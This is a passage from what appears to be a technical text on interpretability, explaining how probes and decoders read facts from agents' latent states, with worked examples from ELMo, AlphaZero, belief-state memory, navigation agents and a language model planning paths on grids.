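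Linear probes have two weaknesses, though. They miss facts that the agent stores nonlinearly, such as the block's angle in Push-T. They can also be more powerful than the word "linear" suggests, because a probe on any layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 numbers to weight.

A baseline probe on the raw observation helps with the second weakness. In Breakout, this baseline showed that the paddle scores meant little. For AlphaZero the comparison isn't quite fair, because the raw input gives the probe only 7,616 numbers, fewer than the trained network does. An untrained network of the same design gives the probe as many numbers as the trained one, so it is a useful second baseline, as it was for the Atari encoders.

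### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured the decoder's own contribution by training it to predict random labels. They first trained decoders to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 possibilities, from the vector that the language model ELMo produced for that word in a sentence. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A decoder can do well on this task only by identifying the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

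Suppose an MLP scores 0.95 on the real fact and 0.90 on the control, a selectivity of 0.05, while a linear probe scores 0.90 and 0.55, a selectivity of 0.35. The MLP is more accurate, but its 0.95 is weak evidence about the latent state because it does nearly as well on a made-up fact. The linear probe's 0.90 is better evidence because the same probe fails to memorise most of the made-up fact. The agent may still represent the real fact even when selectivity is 0.05, but the MLP's accuracy can't show whether it does.

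Hewitt and Liang's actual results had the same pattern (all figures are percentages):

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real types | Random types | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, which suggests that most of the units were useful only for memorising. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not help, and the large MLP's selectivity was 4.1 with 40% dropout.

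The effect of ELMo's training was also clearer in selectivity than in accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang attribute the lower selectivity to the probe using individual words as a shortcut, because they are easier to recognise in the untrained network's vectors.

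A good control is harder to build for chess than for language, because most positions after the opening do not recur the way words do. If every position gets its own random label, no probe, however powerful, can predict the labels of new positions, and the control score will always be close to chance. Such a control can catch leaks between training and test data, but it does not measure how much the probe can compute. To measure that, the random labels need to be attached to something that recurs and that the probe might exploit.

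*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its controls on this principle. Its probes predict whether a latent state from a language model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state came. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. (The score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure.)

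For chess, we could assign a random yes or no to each square the king might stand on. A linear probe could learn this control perfectly from AlphaZero's input, which has a separate number for each of those squares, so the high control score would be due to the layout of the input as much as to the capacity of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem with a method that questions a language model through a prompt. The method scored 74% on random word types, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. According to the paper, the latent states can still contain what the control task requires when the labels are random.

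*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still recommends control tasks, and it goes too far for agents when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A linear probe on the raw board can compute exactly which side has more pieces, and it scores no better than chance if every position has its own random label. Its selectivity is therefore as high as possible, even though no agent is involved.

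### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the whole idea of restraining the decoder. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the latent state and the fact. Let $H(y)$ be the uncertainty about the fact before seeing the latent state, and $H_q(y \mid m)$ the average number of bits by which a probe $q$ is surprised by the true answer. Then

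$$I(m; y) \ge H(y) - H_q(y \mid m).$$

A better probe raises the lower bound on mutual information towards the true value, so experimenters should always use the best probe available. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, because there is no difference between the two in terms of mutual information.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that memorise poorly. The two groups also draw opposite conclusions from the same errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP often mistook names like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals, and suspected that it was combining cues that the language model had kept separate.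 Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead.

The mathematics is right, but in chess we already know the result. If the latent state preserves the board, a perfect probe will recover every fact about the position from that state, whatever the agent has learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept the equivalent conclusion for language, that we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the representations.

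Their experiments also show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information about word types than fastText's. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages tested, because the probes had too little data to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should study how easy information is to extract, but they don't propose a measure of this.

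Other papers have tried to reconcile the two sides. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) still ranks probes by their estimate of mutual information, but acknowledges that this does not measure how the information is arranged among the neurons, which is what it set out to study.

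### Measuring the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort of learning the probe as part of its score. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the latent states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible values. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

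$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid m_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and $S$ is the number of blocks. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot.

For example, 800 yes-or-no labels might be split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block always takes 100 bits to encode. If the agent has already computed the fact, the probe may learn quickly, and the later blocks might take 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 230 bits. If the probe has to work out the fact itself, they might take 1, 0.9 and 0.6 bits per label, for a total of 620 bits. With enough further data the two probes could reach the same accuracy, but the difference in total bits would remain.

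Voita and Titov applied this code to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, before the model takes account of context, a large MLP scored 93.7% on the real word types and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy therefore made the random types seem better represented, but their code was longer, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real types. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the ten probe designs they tried on these vectors, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten. A second kind of code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe, also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Hidden layers that began with 1,000 units ended with 33 to 75 on the real task and 137 to 481 on the random one.

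The method also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger set of sentences, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights, while the code was about 50% longer for the random version. A short code still doesn't prove that the agent computed the fact being decoded. Some facts are easy to learn from the raw board, so the experimenter also needs the code length for the raw observation.

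Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. Their definition starts from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Usable information is the improvement in prediction that the latent state allows the best member of this family:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(m \to y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[m](y)\right].$$

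Here $f[m](y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the true answer given $m$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability it assigns with no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions of a quantity with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is $R^2$ multiplied by the quantity's variance, so an $R^2$ score for a linear probe is already an estimate of usable information.

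Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code. In the bishop example, with all squares equally likely, $a$ and $b$ together contain one bit of mutual information about the square's colour, but the information usable by logistic regression is 0 bits before the layer adds $ab$ and 1 bit afterwards.

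This resolves the conflict with the data processing inequality, but the experimenter still has to choose $\mathcal{V}$. Linear decoders are a reasonable choice, since the next layer of a network also begins by taking weighted sums. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures how much usable information about a fact the representation adds beyond what another variable provides. If that variable were the raw board, it would measure what the agent's computation has made available to the decoder.

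### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero throughout its training, using only its neural network and not the search through future moves that normally accompanies it. They saved copies of the network during a million training steps and fitted a separate probe for every concept at each of the 20 blocks of layers in every copy. They programmed 116 of the concepts themselves, such as whether a player has a pinned piece. Others included the scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine.

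The positions came from 100,000 recorded human games. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and, for the numerical concepts, 30,000 to test it. For a numerical concept $c$ they minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top m_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda|b| .$$

The $\lVert w\rVert_1$ penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. The probe's score was $R^2$ for numerical concepts and, for yes-or-no concepts, the fraction of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy that it closed.

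Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's activations. Their $R^2$ started to climb after about 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth block onwards, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. For many other concepts, the probes' accuracy began to improve at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, their accuracy for a threat of checkmate rose from block to block. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead, including at the opponent's replies.

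Some concepts were easiest to read in the middle of the network. In well-trained copies, the scores for threats and for the difference in material (the value of the pieces on each side) peaked at an early block and then fell sharply, so an experimenter who probed only the last layer would have missed this information. Either the later blocks discard it after using it, or they store it in a form that a sparse linear probe can't read.

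The number of pieces each player has was readable everywhere, including from the input and before any training, so being able to read it isn't evidence of what AlphaZero learned. The difference between the two numbers became readable only after training. A linear probe without the penalty could compute this difference from the input by adding one side's pieces and subtracting the other's. McGrath and colleagues attribute the probe's failure on the input to the penalty, and conclude that the trained network stores the difference compactly. This is useful to know about the network's format, but it also means that a low baseline on the input doesn't always show that the agent had anything difficult to compute.

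Their random control gave each position a random number as its label, so it has the weakness described above. The training curves are much better evidence. Suppose a probe scores 0.8 on the finished agent. If the same kind of probe also scored 0.8 before training, training did not make the fact readable. If it scored 0.1, the change must have come from the agent, because the positions, labels, type of probe and number of inputs were the same. The starting score already includes whatever the decoder can work out from an untrained network, so separating the decoder's contribution from the agent's requires both scores.

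The curves also show when a concept appeared, so an experimenter can compare that timing with changes in play. AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, when many concepts also became readable. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between different copies before seeing the other results. He judged that the copy from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of the value of pieces, while the one from 32,000 steps understood it well. A second training run produced similar curves. However, unless the activations are rescaled, the penalty has less effect on a layer with larger activations, so a score could also rise because the activations grew.

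McGrath and colleagues discuss several limits of their work. A sparse probe may miss a concept that the network encodes across many squares, such as a threat that it marks on whichever square the queen occupies. No particular score establishes that a concept is present. The labels for complex concepts come from Stockfish's evaluations, so a low score may mean only that AlphaZero evaluates threats differently. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the human concept.

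Among the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off, it rated 12 too favourably for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such exchanges because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them. Although the probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, these errors seem to reflect AlphaZero's evaluation of the positions. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a follow-up that searched AlphaZero for concepts new to human players, was also limited to sparse linear concepts.

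### The same test on smaller boards

Training AlphaZero is too expensive for most research groups. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, repeated the experiment with two small chess agents that they trained themselves. One played on a four-by-five board and learned from 25,000 games against itself, and the other played on a six-by-six board and learned from 200,000. They probed for four yes-or-no concepts, using 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions for each. No database of human games exists for these boards, so they generated positions by having saved copies of the agents play each other with some random moves.

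In the smaller agent, material advantage became readable first, followed by a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training and a possible checkmate after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that material comes first because having more pieces is a simple and reliable sign of who will win, even when both players move almost at random. AlphaZero also learned the value of pieces before subtler concepts such as king safety.

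In the six-by-six agent, material advantage and the possibility of checkmate were readable before training began. If Hammersborg and Strümke had tested only the trained agent, they might have credited training with both concepts. They attribute the result before training to the larger network and its skip connections, which carry information from earlier layers forward unchanged. This is easy to believe for material, because counting pieces takes only a weighted sum of the board. Checkmate is harder to explain, and the probe may have used a simpler fact that often accompanies it, such as a large advantage in pieces. A probe on the raw board would help to test this, but Hammersborg and Strümke do not report one. Their check with random labels gave a score of about 0 in every layer, but almost any probe would have given the same result.

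The smaller agent, by contrast, drew almost all its games, which is the result of best play on that board, but the probes found only a weak representation of whether its king was in check. The agent may play well without explicitly representing check, or it may represent check in a form that a sparse linear probe cannot read.

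## Facts out of view: memory and belief

A chessboard is always in full view, but the red cube disappears from the image when the agent turns away. A decoder can then locate the cube only if the latent state retains information from earlier images. The cube also has to start each episode in a new place, because otherwise the decoder could learn its location from the labels and ignore the latent state.

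### The belief state and its update

The most an agent could keep about the present state of the world is the belief state. If $s$ is a possible state of the room and $h_t$ the history up to step $t$, it is

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t).$$

When the agent takes action $a_t$ and receives observation $o_{t+1}$, the belief changes in two steps. The first accounts for what the action may have done:

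$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The second applies Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{p(o_{t+1} \mid s')\, \bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(o_{t+1} \mid s'')\, \bar b_{t+1}(s'')}.$$

Suppose the cube is equally likely to be in any of four corners, and the agent looks at one corner and finds it empty. The probability of that corner falls from 1/4 to 0, and each of the others rises to 1/3. If the light is so poor that the agent misses a cube in plain view 10% of the time, the probability of the empty-looking corner falls only to 0.025/0.775, or about 0.03. The agent then looks at a stretch of wall between the corners. Neither step changes the probabilities this time, because the cube doesn't move and the image of the wall is equally likely wherever the cube is. An ideal agent would therefore remember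 what it had learned about the cube's location however long it looked away.

A trained agent's update function $f$ may approximate these sums, and the experimenter wants to know how closely.

### What a decoder trained on the truth estimates

The labels are true positions, not beliefs. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for such decoders, the decoder pays $-\log q(y \mid m)$ when the true answer is $y$. For a given latent state $m$, its average loss is

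$$-\sum_y P(y \mid m) \log q(y \mid m) = H(y \mid m) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid m)\big).$$

The loss is lowest when $q$ equals $P$, because the KL divergence is then zero. A flexible enough decoder trained on enough data therefore learns $P(y \mid m)$, which is how often $y$ is true among recorded moments with latent state $m$. This probability expresses the evidence that the latent state carries about the fact.

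For example, an agent sees an arrow at the start of an episode and then walks down a corridor to two doors. The reward is behind either door equally often, and the arrow points to the correct one 80% of the time. If the latent state keeps the arrow's direction, the best decoder gives the door it pointed to a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.500 \text{ nats},$$

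where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. No decoder can do better on average, because the history contains no other clue. A decoder without access to the latent state would give each door 0.5 and lose $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

Now suppose the agent forgets the arrow in half the episodes, leaving that part of the latent state blank. The decoder's loss is 0.500 nats when the agent remembers the arrow and 0.693 when it forgets, an average of about 0.597. This is midway between the two limits, so the agent has kept half of the available information. The loss is this low only because the decoder can tell when the arrow is missing. If forgetting replaced the arrow with a random one, the stored arrow would be right 65% of the time and the loss would rise to 0.647. The decoder would pick the right door in 65% of episodes in both cases, so accuracy alone could not distinguish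 them.

The latent state holds only the direction of an arrow, and the decoder learned the arrow's reliability from the labels, so the figure of 0.8 need not be the agent's own estimate. An agent that behaved as if the arrow were never wrong could have the same latent state. If the experimenter refitted the decoder on recordings in which the arrow was right 60% of the time, the decoder would output 0.6 for the same latent state, even though the agent had not changed.

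A decoder's uncertainty doesn't show that the agent represents its own ignorance. The decoder would also give a 50–50 answer if the latent state contained nothing about the doors.

### Position decoders for agents that learn to predict

Early work on decoding hidden facts used agents that moved without any reward and learned only to predict their observations. In 2018 Guo and colleagues let one wander at random through a square gridworld, where it could see only the five-by-five patch around it. Early in the episode they show, the patch revealed nothing about the agent's position, and the decoder's estimate narrowed only as the agent's moves ruled positions out. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the estimate shrank to three neighbouring positions, and after another 20 steps it narrowed to one. The gradual narrowing is better evidence of memory than the initial uncertainty, because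 a latent state that held only the current view could not produce that narrowing.

Guo and colleagues then moved to four three-dimensional environments in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated first-person worlds. Their main method, CPC|Action, trained the network to tell a real future observation from a randomly chosen one, given the latent state and the agent's next actions. The decoder was a small neural network that also received the agent's starting position. The table gives the decoder's loss on new episodes when CPC|Action predicted either one step or up to 30 steps ahead.

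| Environment | Agent's position, 1 step | Agent's position, 30 steps | Objects, 1 step | Objects, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, objects always in the same places | 0.689 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Room, objects in random places | 2.274 | 0.689 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| Maze, objects in random places | 0.638 | 0.182 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Terrain, drawn from a fixed set of maps | 3.348 | 1.589 | 0.312 | 0.139 |

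Predicting further ahead made the agent's own position much easier to decode from the latent state in every environment. It did not help the decoder locate randomly placed objects, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the latent state held no information about them. Object loss was lowest in the room with fixed objects, where the decoder had probably memorised their positions and needed nothing from the latent state. On the terrain, Guo and colleagues believe that the latent state identified the map and the decoder supplied the positions of the objects on it.

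The room with random objects also shows how $P(y \mid m)$ can differ from the belief state. The room was nearly symmetrical, and only faint pulses of light moving along the walls distinguished one side from the other. The decoder often spread its prediction over mirror-image positions. An ideal belief state would have been more certain, because the observations contained enough evidence to tell the two sides apart, but the latent state had not kept that evidence in a form the decoder could use.

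Guo and colleagues suspected that the networks forgot objects because remembering them hardly improved prediction. They tested this in a small room with two objects. In one version, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which changed the view completely. In the other, the objects did nothing. With CPC|Action, the decoder's loss for the objects' positions fell from 0.164 when the objects did nothing to 0.086 when they teleported the agent. With a network that predicted the next image, it fell from 0.148 to 0.108.

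Teleporting may also have changed how often the objects were in view, so the lower losses are not conclusive by themselves. The example episodes give more direct evidence. The objects that did nothing disappeared from the decoder's output as soon as the agent turned away, while the teleporting ones stayed in it after the agent had moved elsewhere. When the agent had seen only one of the two, the decoder also ruled out places where the agent had looked for the second without finding it, as the Bayesian update requires.

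*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) explains why predicting only the next image does little to train a network to remember. The last few images almost determine the next one, so the network can predict it well without using anything older, and training barely adjusts the older memory. Predicting the distant future requires knowledge of the wider surroundings. Their model, SimCore, starts from the latent state, steps forward using only the agent's actions, and generates the image the agent will see many steps later.

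They tested it in a simulated city of randomly placed coloured blocks, where the agent followed a scripted policy and walked from one random location to another. One decoder predicted the agent's position, and another drew a map of the city from above. Each block appeared on the decoded map when the agent first saw it and stayed there after the agent could no longer see it.

The best training method depended on which fact was being decoded. A contrastive method gave the most accurate positions but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that information about exact location helps the network distinguish one moment from another, while it can distinguish cities without a map. Image generation combined with a compressed memory gave the best maps, with a mean squared error of about 117 at 12 steps ahead. The contrastive method's map error was about 160 at one step ahead, but the two setups also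 differed in memory and prediction distance.

Another memory design kept every past vector, but the maps decoded from it were worse than those decoded from the compressed memory. Gregor and colleagues think the information was probably in the memory but hard for their decoder to extract.

The red cube test comes from *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Pires and colleagues, 2020). Its method, PBL, predicts learned summaries of future observations instead of the images. It also trains those summaries to predict the agent's latent state at the same moment, so that they come to reflect the history that led to that state. A random policy moved the agent around a small room with one cube in a random place, and the decoder marked the cube's position on a grid seen from above. No gradient passed from the decoder to the agent.

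The comparison was a version of PBL whose summaries were fixed random functions of the observations. With both versions, the decoder could locate the cube shortly after it came into view. Later in the episode, after the agent had looked away, standard PBL preserved the position much better, and its overall decoding loss was also lower. The snapshots only illustrate the forgetting in single episodes; plotting the loss against the number of steps since the cube was last visible would measure it directly.

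### Memory in agents trained to win or arrive

None of these decoding tests shows that an agent pursuing a reward would keep such facts. The Capture the Flag agents of Jaderberg and colleagues are better evidence. They received only the screen's pixels and the game's points, and they had to cooperate with teammates who were often elsewhere. Jaderberg and colleagues probed the agents for 200 yes-or-no facts, some of them about the past, such as whether the agent had recently seen a teammate. The probes could read more of the 200 facts as training went on.

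A high score on whether the agent has recently seen a teammate does not by itself show memory, because a teammate who is on the screen now also counts as recently seen. Only the frames where the teammate is out of view require memory, so the score on those frames is the relevant one. Each agent also learned its own internal reward signal to supplement the win or loss at the end of the match.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents with no camera or touch sensor, so their whole environment was out of view. The agents had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house, given only the goal's coordinates and their own movements, and were rewarded for approaching and reaching it. They succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, at about 63% of the best possible path efficiency. A simple wall-following program that always turned the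 better way reached only 46% efficiency.

The agent needed memory to succeed. Wijmans and colleagues limited it to its last $k$ observations and found that it almost never succeeded at $k = 1$. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000, a span over which an agent typically travelled 89 metres.

A linear probe on the frozen latent state was 98% accurate at predicting whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe restricted to 10 of the 3,072 neurons was still 96% accurate. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but always giving the more common answer would be a better baseline. Detecting a collision also needs little memory, because the agent can compare the movement it attempted with the movement it made.

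The maps are stronger evidence of long memory. Wijmans and colleagues decoded detailed floor plans from the agent's latent state, showing where the agent could walk. A decoder could draw part of such a plan even if the agent hadn't stored one, since the agent's own path is walkable by definition and houses have regular shapes. In another experiment, which didn't depend on a map decoder, they copied the latent state of an agent that had finished its journey into a second blind agent, then gave the second agent the same journey. It did far better than without the copied memory, and it took shortcuts that left out the first agent's detours.

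The decoded maps also omitted excursions that had not helped the agent reach its goal, so a place missing from a map may be one that the agent visited and forgot. In another experiment, the agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates. It learned the shortest paths and always succeeded there, but it always failed in new houses. A network can store facts that never change in its weights, so its latent state does not need to contain them.

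### When reward alone teaches the hidden state

Reward taught the blind agents to remember, but *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) shows that reward often fails to teach memory. Its tasks are finite automata, machines with a few states and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol. The even-or-odd task described earlier is one of them, with two states. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the environment draws the rest at random. The agent gets a reward only at the end, if the machine finishes in an accepting state, such as "even".

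The history fully determines the state, so a perfect belief state would give one state a probability of 1. The study therefore tests whether an agent can compute and remember a hidden fact, and leaves out uncertainty. Its advantage is that the best possible success rate can be calculated exactly. With $r$ steps left in state $q$, it is

$$V(q, r) = c \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1),$$

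where $\delta$ gives the next state, $c$ is the share of symbols the agent chooses, and $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others. In the even-or-odd task with $c = 0.5$, an ideal agent can always win when it chooses the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, for a total of 75%. Random play wins 50%, or 0.67 of the best.

A2C, the weak algorithm that left the state almost unreadable, reached 0.66 of the best reward. Training it for five times as long made no difference on this task but helped on a similar one, in which the agent has to track the remainder of a binary number after division by 3. The agent's reward on that task rose from 0.51 to 0.95 of the best, and the probe's margin over always guessing the most common answer rose from 2 to 34 percentage points. PPO did worse as the number of remainders grew. With three remainders, its probe margin was almost equal to that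 of an agent that also trained on the true state. With eleven, its margin was 31% as large as that agent's.

The paper offers a possible explanation for these failures. Suppose the agent chooses a symbol early in the even-or-odd task, and a later symbol is random. The final count is then equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent chose, so the reward says nothing about that choice. For an agent whose later choices do not yet respond to what it sees, the learning signal from a choice with $s$ steps still to come is at most proportional to

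$$\big(c + (1-c)\sigma\big)^s,$$

where $\sigma$ is the most that one random symbol can preserve of a difference between states. For even or odd $\sigma = 0$, so with $c = 0.5$ and ten steps left the factor is about 0.001. For remainders after division by 5, $\sigma$ is about 0.81 and the factor is 0.37. An agent that does respond to later symbols can escape the limit, so the argument explains why learning might stall at the start without proving that it must.

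This suggests that agents are likely to fail to learn the state when no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. The current state then depends on the whole history of symbols, so the agent can't recover it from the last few. PPO agents failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 random automata of this kind and in 20 of 50 other automata, where failure means that the probe's average recovery was below 0.5. Networks trained directly on the true states learned them in all 153, so the failures came from learning by reward and not from the design of the network. High reward without a readable state was rare, as only two of the 106 failures reached 85% of the best possible reward.

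These results come from an on-policy probe, which is trained and tested on recordings of the agent's own play. Such a probe can score better than it should if the agent spends most of its time in a few states. To check for this, the study also fitted an off-policy probe by feeding random play through the same frozen agent. The number of failures rose from 106 to 112, with 102 common to both probes. Recovery of remainders after division by 5 fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

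On that task, adding a symbol to the observations that revealed the state on about one step in ten raised the agent's reward from about 0.50 to 0.90 of the best and the probe's margin from 17 to 38 points. Also training the agent to predict this symbol raised the margin to 47. When the extra symbols were pure noise, predicting them did not help. Similarly, with the teleporting objects, predicting future observations preserved a fact only when the fact affected those observations.

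A readable state does not guarantee good play either. In a task where the last four symbols had to be 1000, the probe beat always guessing the most common answer by 62 points, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best reward. To find out whether agents use the state, the study shifted the latent state along the direction the probe associates with a different state, then checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one the automaton's rule predicts. As a control, it made shifts of the same size in a random direction. Zhang's experiment on IRIS lacked this control.

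In seven agents with extra training on the state, the shift produced the predicted action in 32 to 68% of cases, against 0 to 21% for random directions. In five agents trained on reward alone, for a task where the last symbols had to be 101, it did so in 4 to 47% of cases, against 4 to 7% for random directions. In two of these five, the shift did no better than a random direction. So agents given the same training on the same task can apparently differ in whether they use a readable state.

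### When the readout is wrong

If an agent walks away from the goal and the decoder places the goal in the direction it is walking, the agent may have been mistaken about the goal's position, or the decoder may have been wrong by coincidence. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move towards a goal in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model could see each full grid as text, so the experiment did not test memory of hidden facts, but the model's latent state could still represent the grid inaccurately.

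Arghal and colleagues recorded the latent state at three positions in the text just before the model began its written reasoning. Their decoder took one of these vectors and a cell's coordinates and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A neural-network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe in the same setting. The decoded maps were blurred, with several cells near the true goal also marked as the goal. The cell rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

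Arghal and colleagues then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

However, many mistakes can be optimal on a wrong map by chance. On an open grid, a step up is optimal for any goal in a higher row, so roughly half of all mistakes would be optimal even for a goal placed at random. On the grids with few walls, 88% and 82% of mistakes were optimal on the decoded map, well above that level. The proportion was about 50% and 48% on denser grids and 37% in mazes without loops. A fairer baseline would move the decoded goal by the same distance in a random direction and count how many mistakes are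 optimal on the altered map.

The decoded maps also made more correct moves look wrong than wrong moves look correct. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded maps. If the maps accurately showed what the model acted on, its moves should fit them better than they fit the true grid.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to choosing a single cell from a blurred map. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, so the fit would improve even if the extra positions were arbitrary. Repeating the test with the same number of random nearby positions would provide a baseline.

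A decoder trained on true labels also cannot reveal a mistake that the agent always makes. If an agent always represented the red cube a metre too far to the left, the decoder would learn to shift its estimate a metre to the right and report the correct position. The decoder can expose a mistake only when the agent's latent state resembles states that usually occur when a different fact is true.

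Refitting the decoder on different sets of episodes helps identify such cases. If the new decoders put the goal in different wrong cells, the error probably comes from the fitting. If they all choose the same wrong cell, the latent state probably contains misleading evidence, although decoders of the same type can share a weakness. Even then, the agent may not have used that part of its latent state. GPT-OSS-20B could reread the text of the grid while it reasoned, and the accuracy of the decoded maps dropped from 75% to 60% by the end of its reasoning.

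Arghal and colleagues also changed the latent state directly, using values from grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced the values in every layer at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the model gave its action. Changing a single layer at the positions where the decoder had read its maps had no effect. These preliminary experiments leave open the possibility that the model took the goal's position from somewhere else. If it did, a wrong map at those positions would not explain a wrong move.

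## Answering questions and describing scenes in words

An experimenter using probes would need one to locate the red cube, another to identify the colour of the chair next to it, and a third to count the blue objects. The number of probes grows quickly when questions compare objects. With 50 possible shapes, there are 2,450 questions like "Are there the same number of tables as chairs?" In 2020, Das and colleagues replaced these separate probes with a single decoder that takes a question in English and gives a one-word answer.

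### A decoder that takes a question

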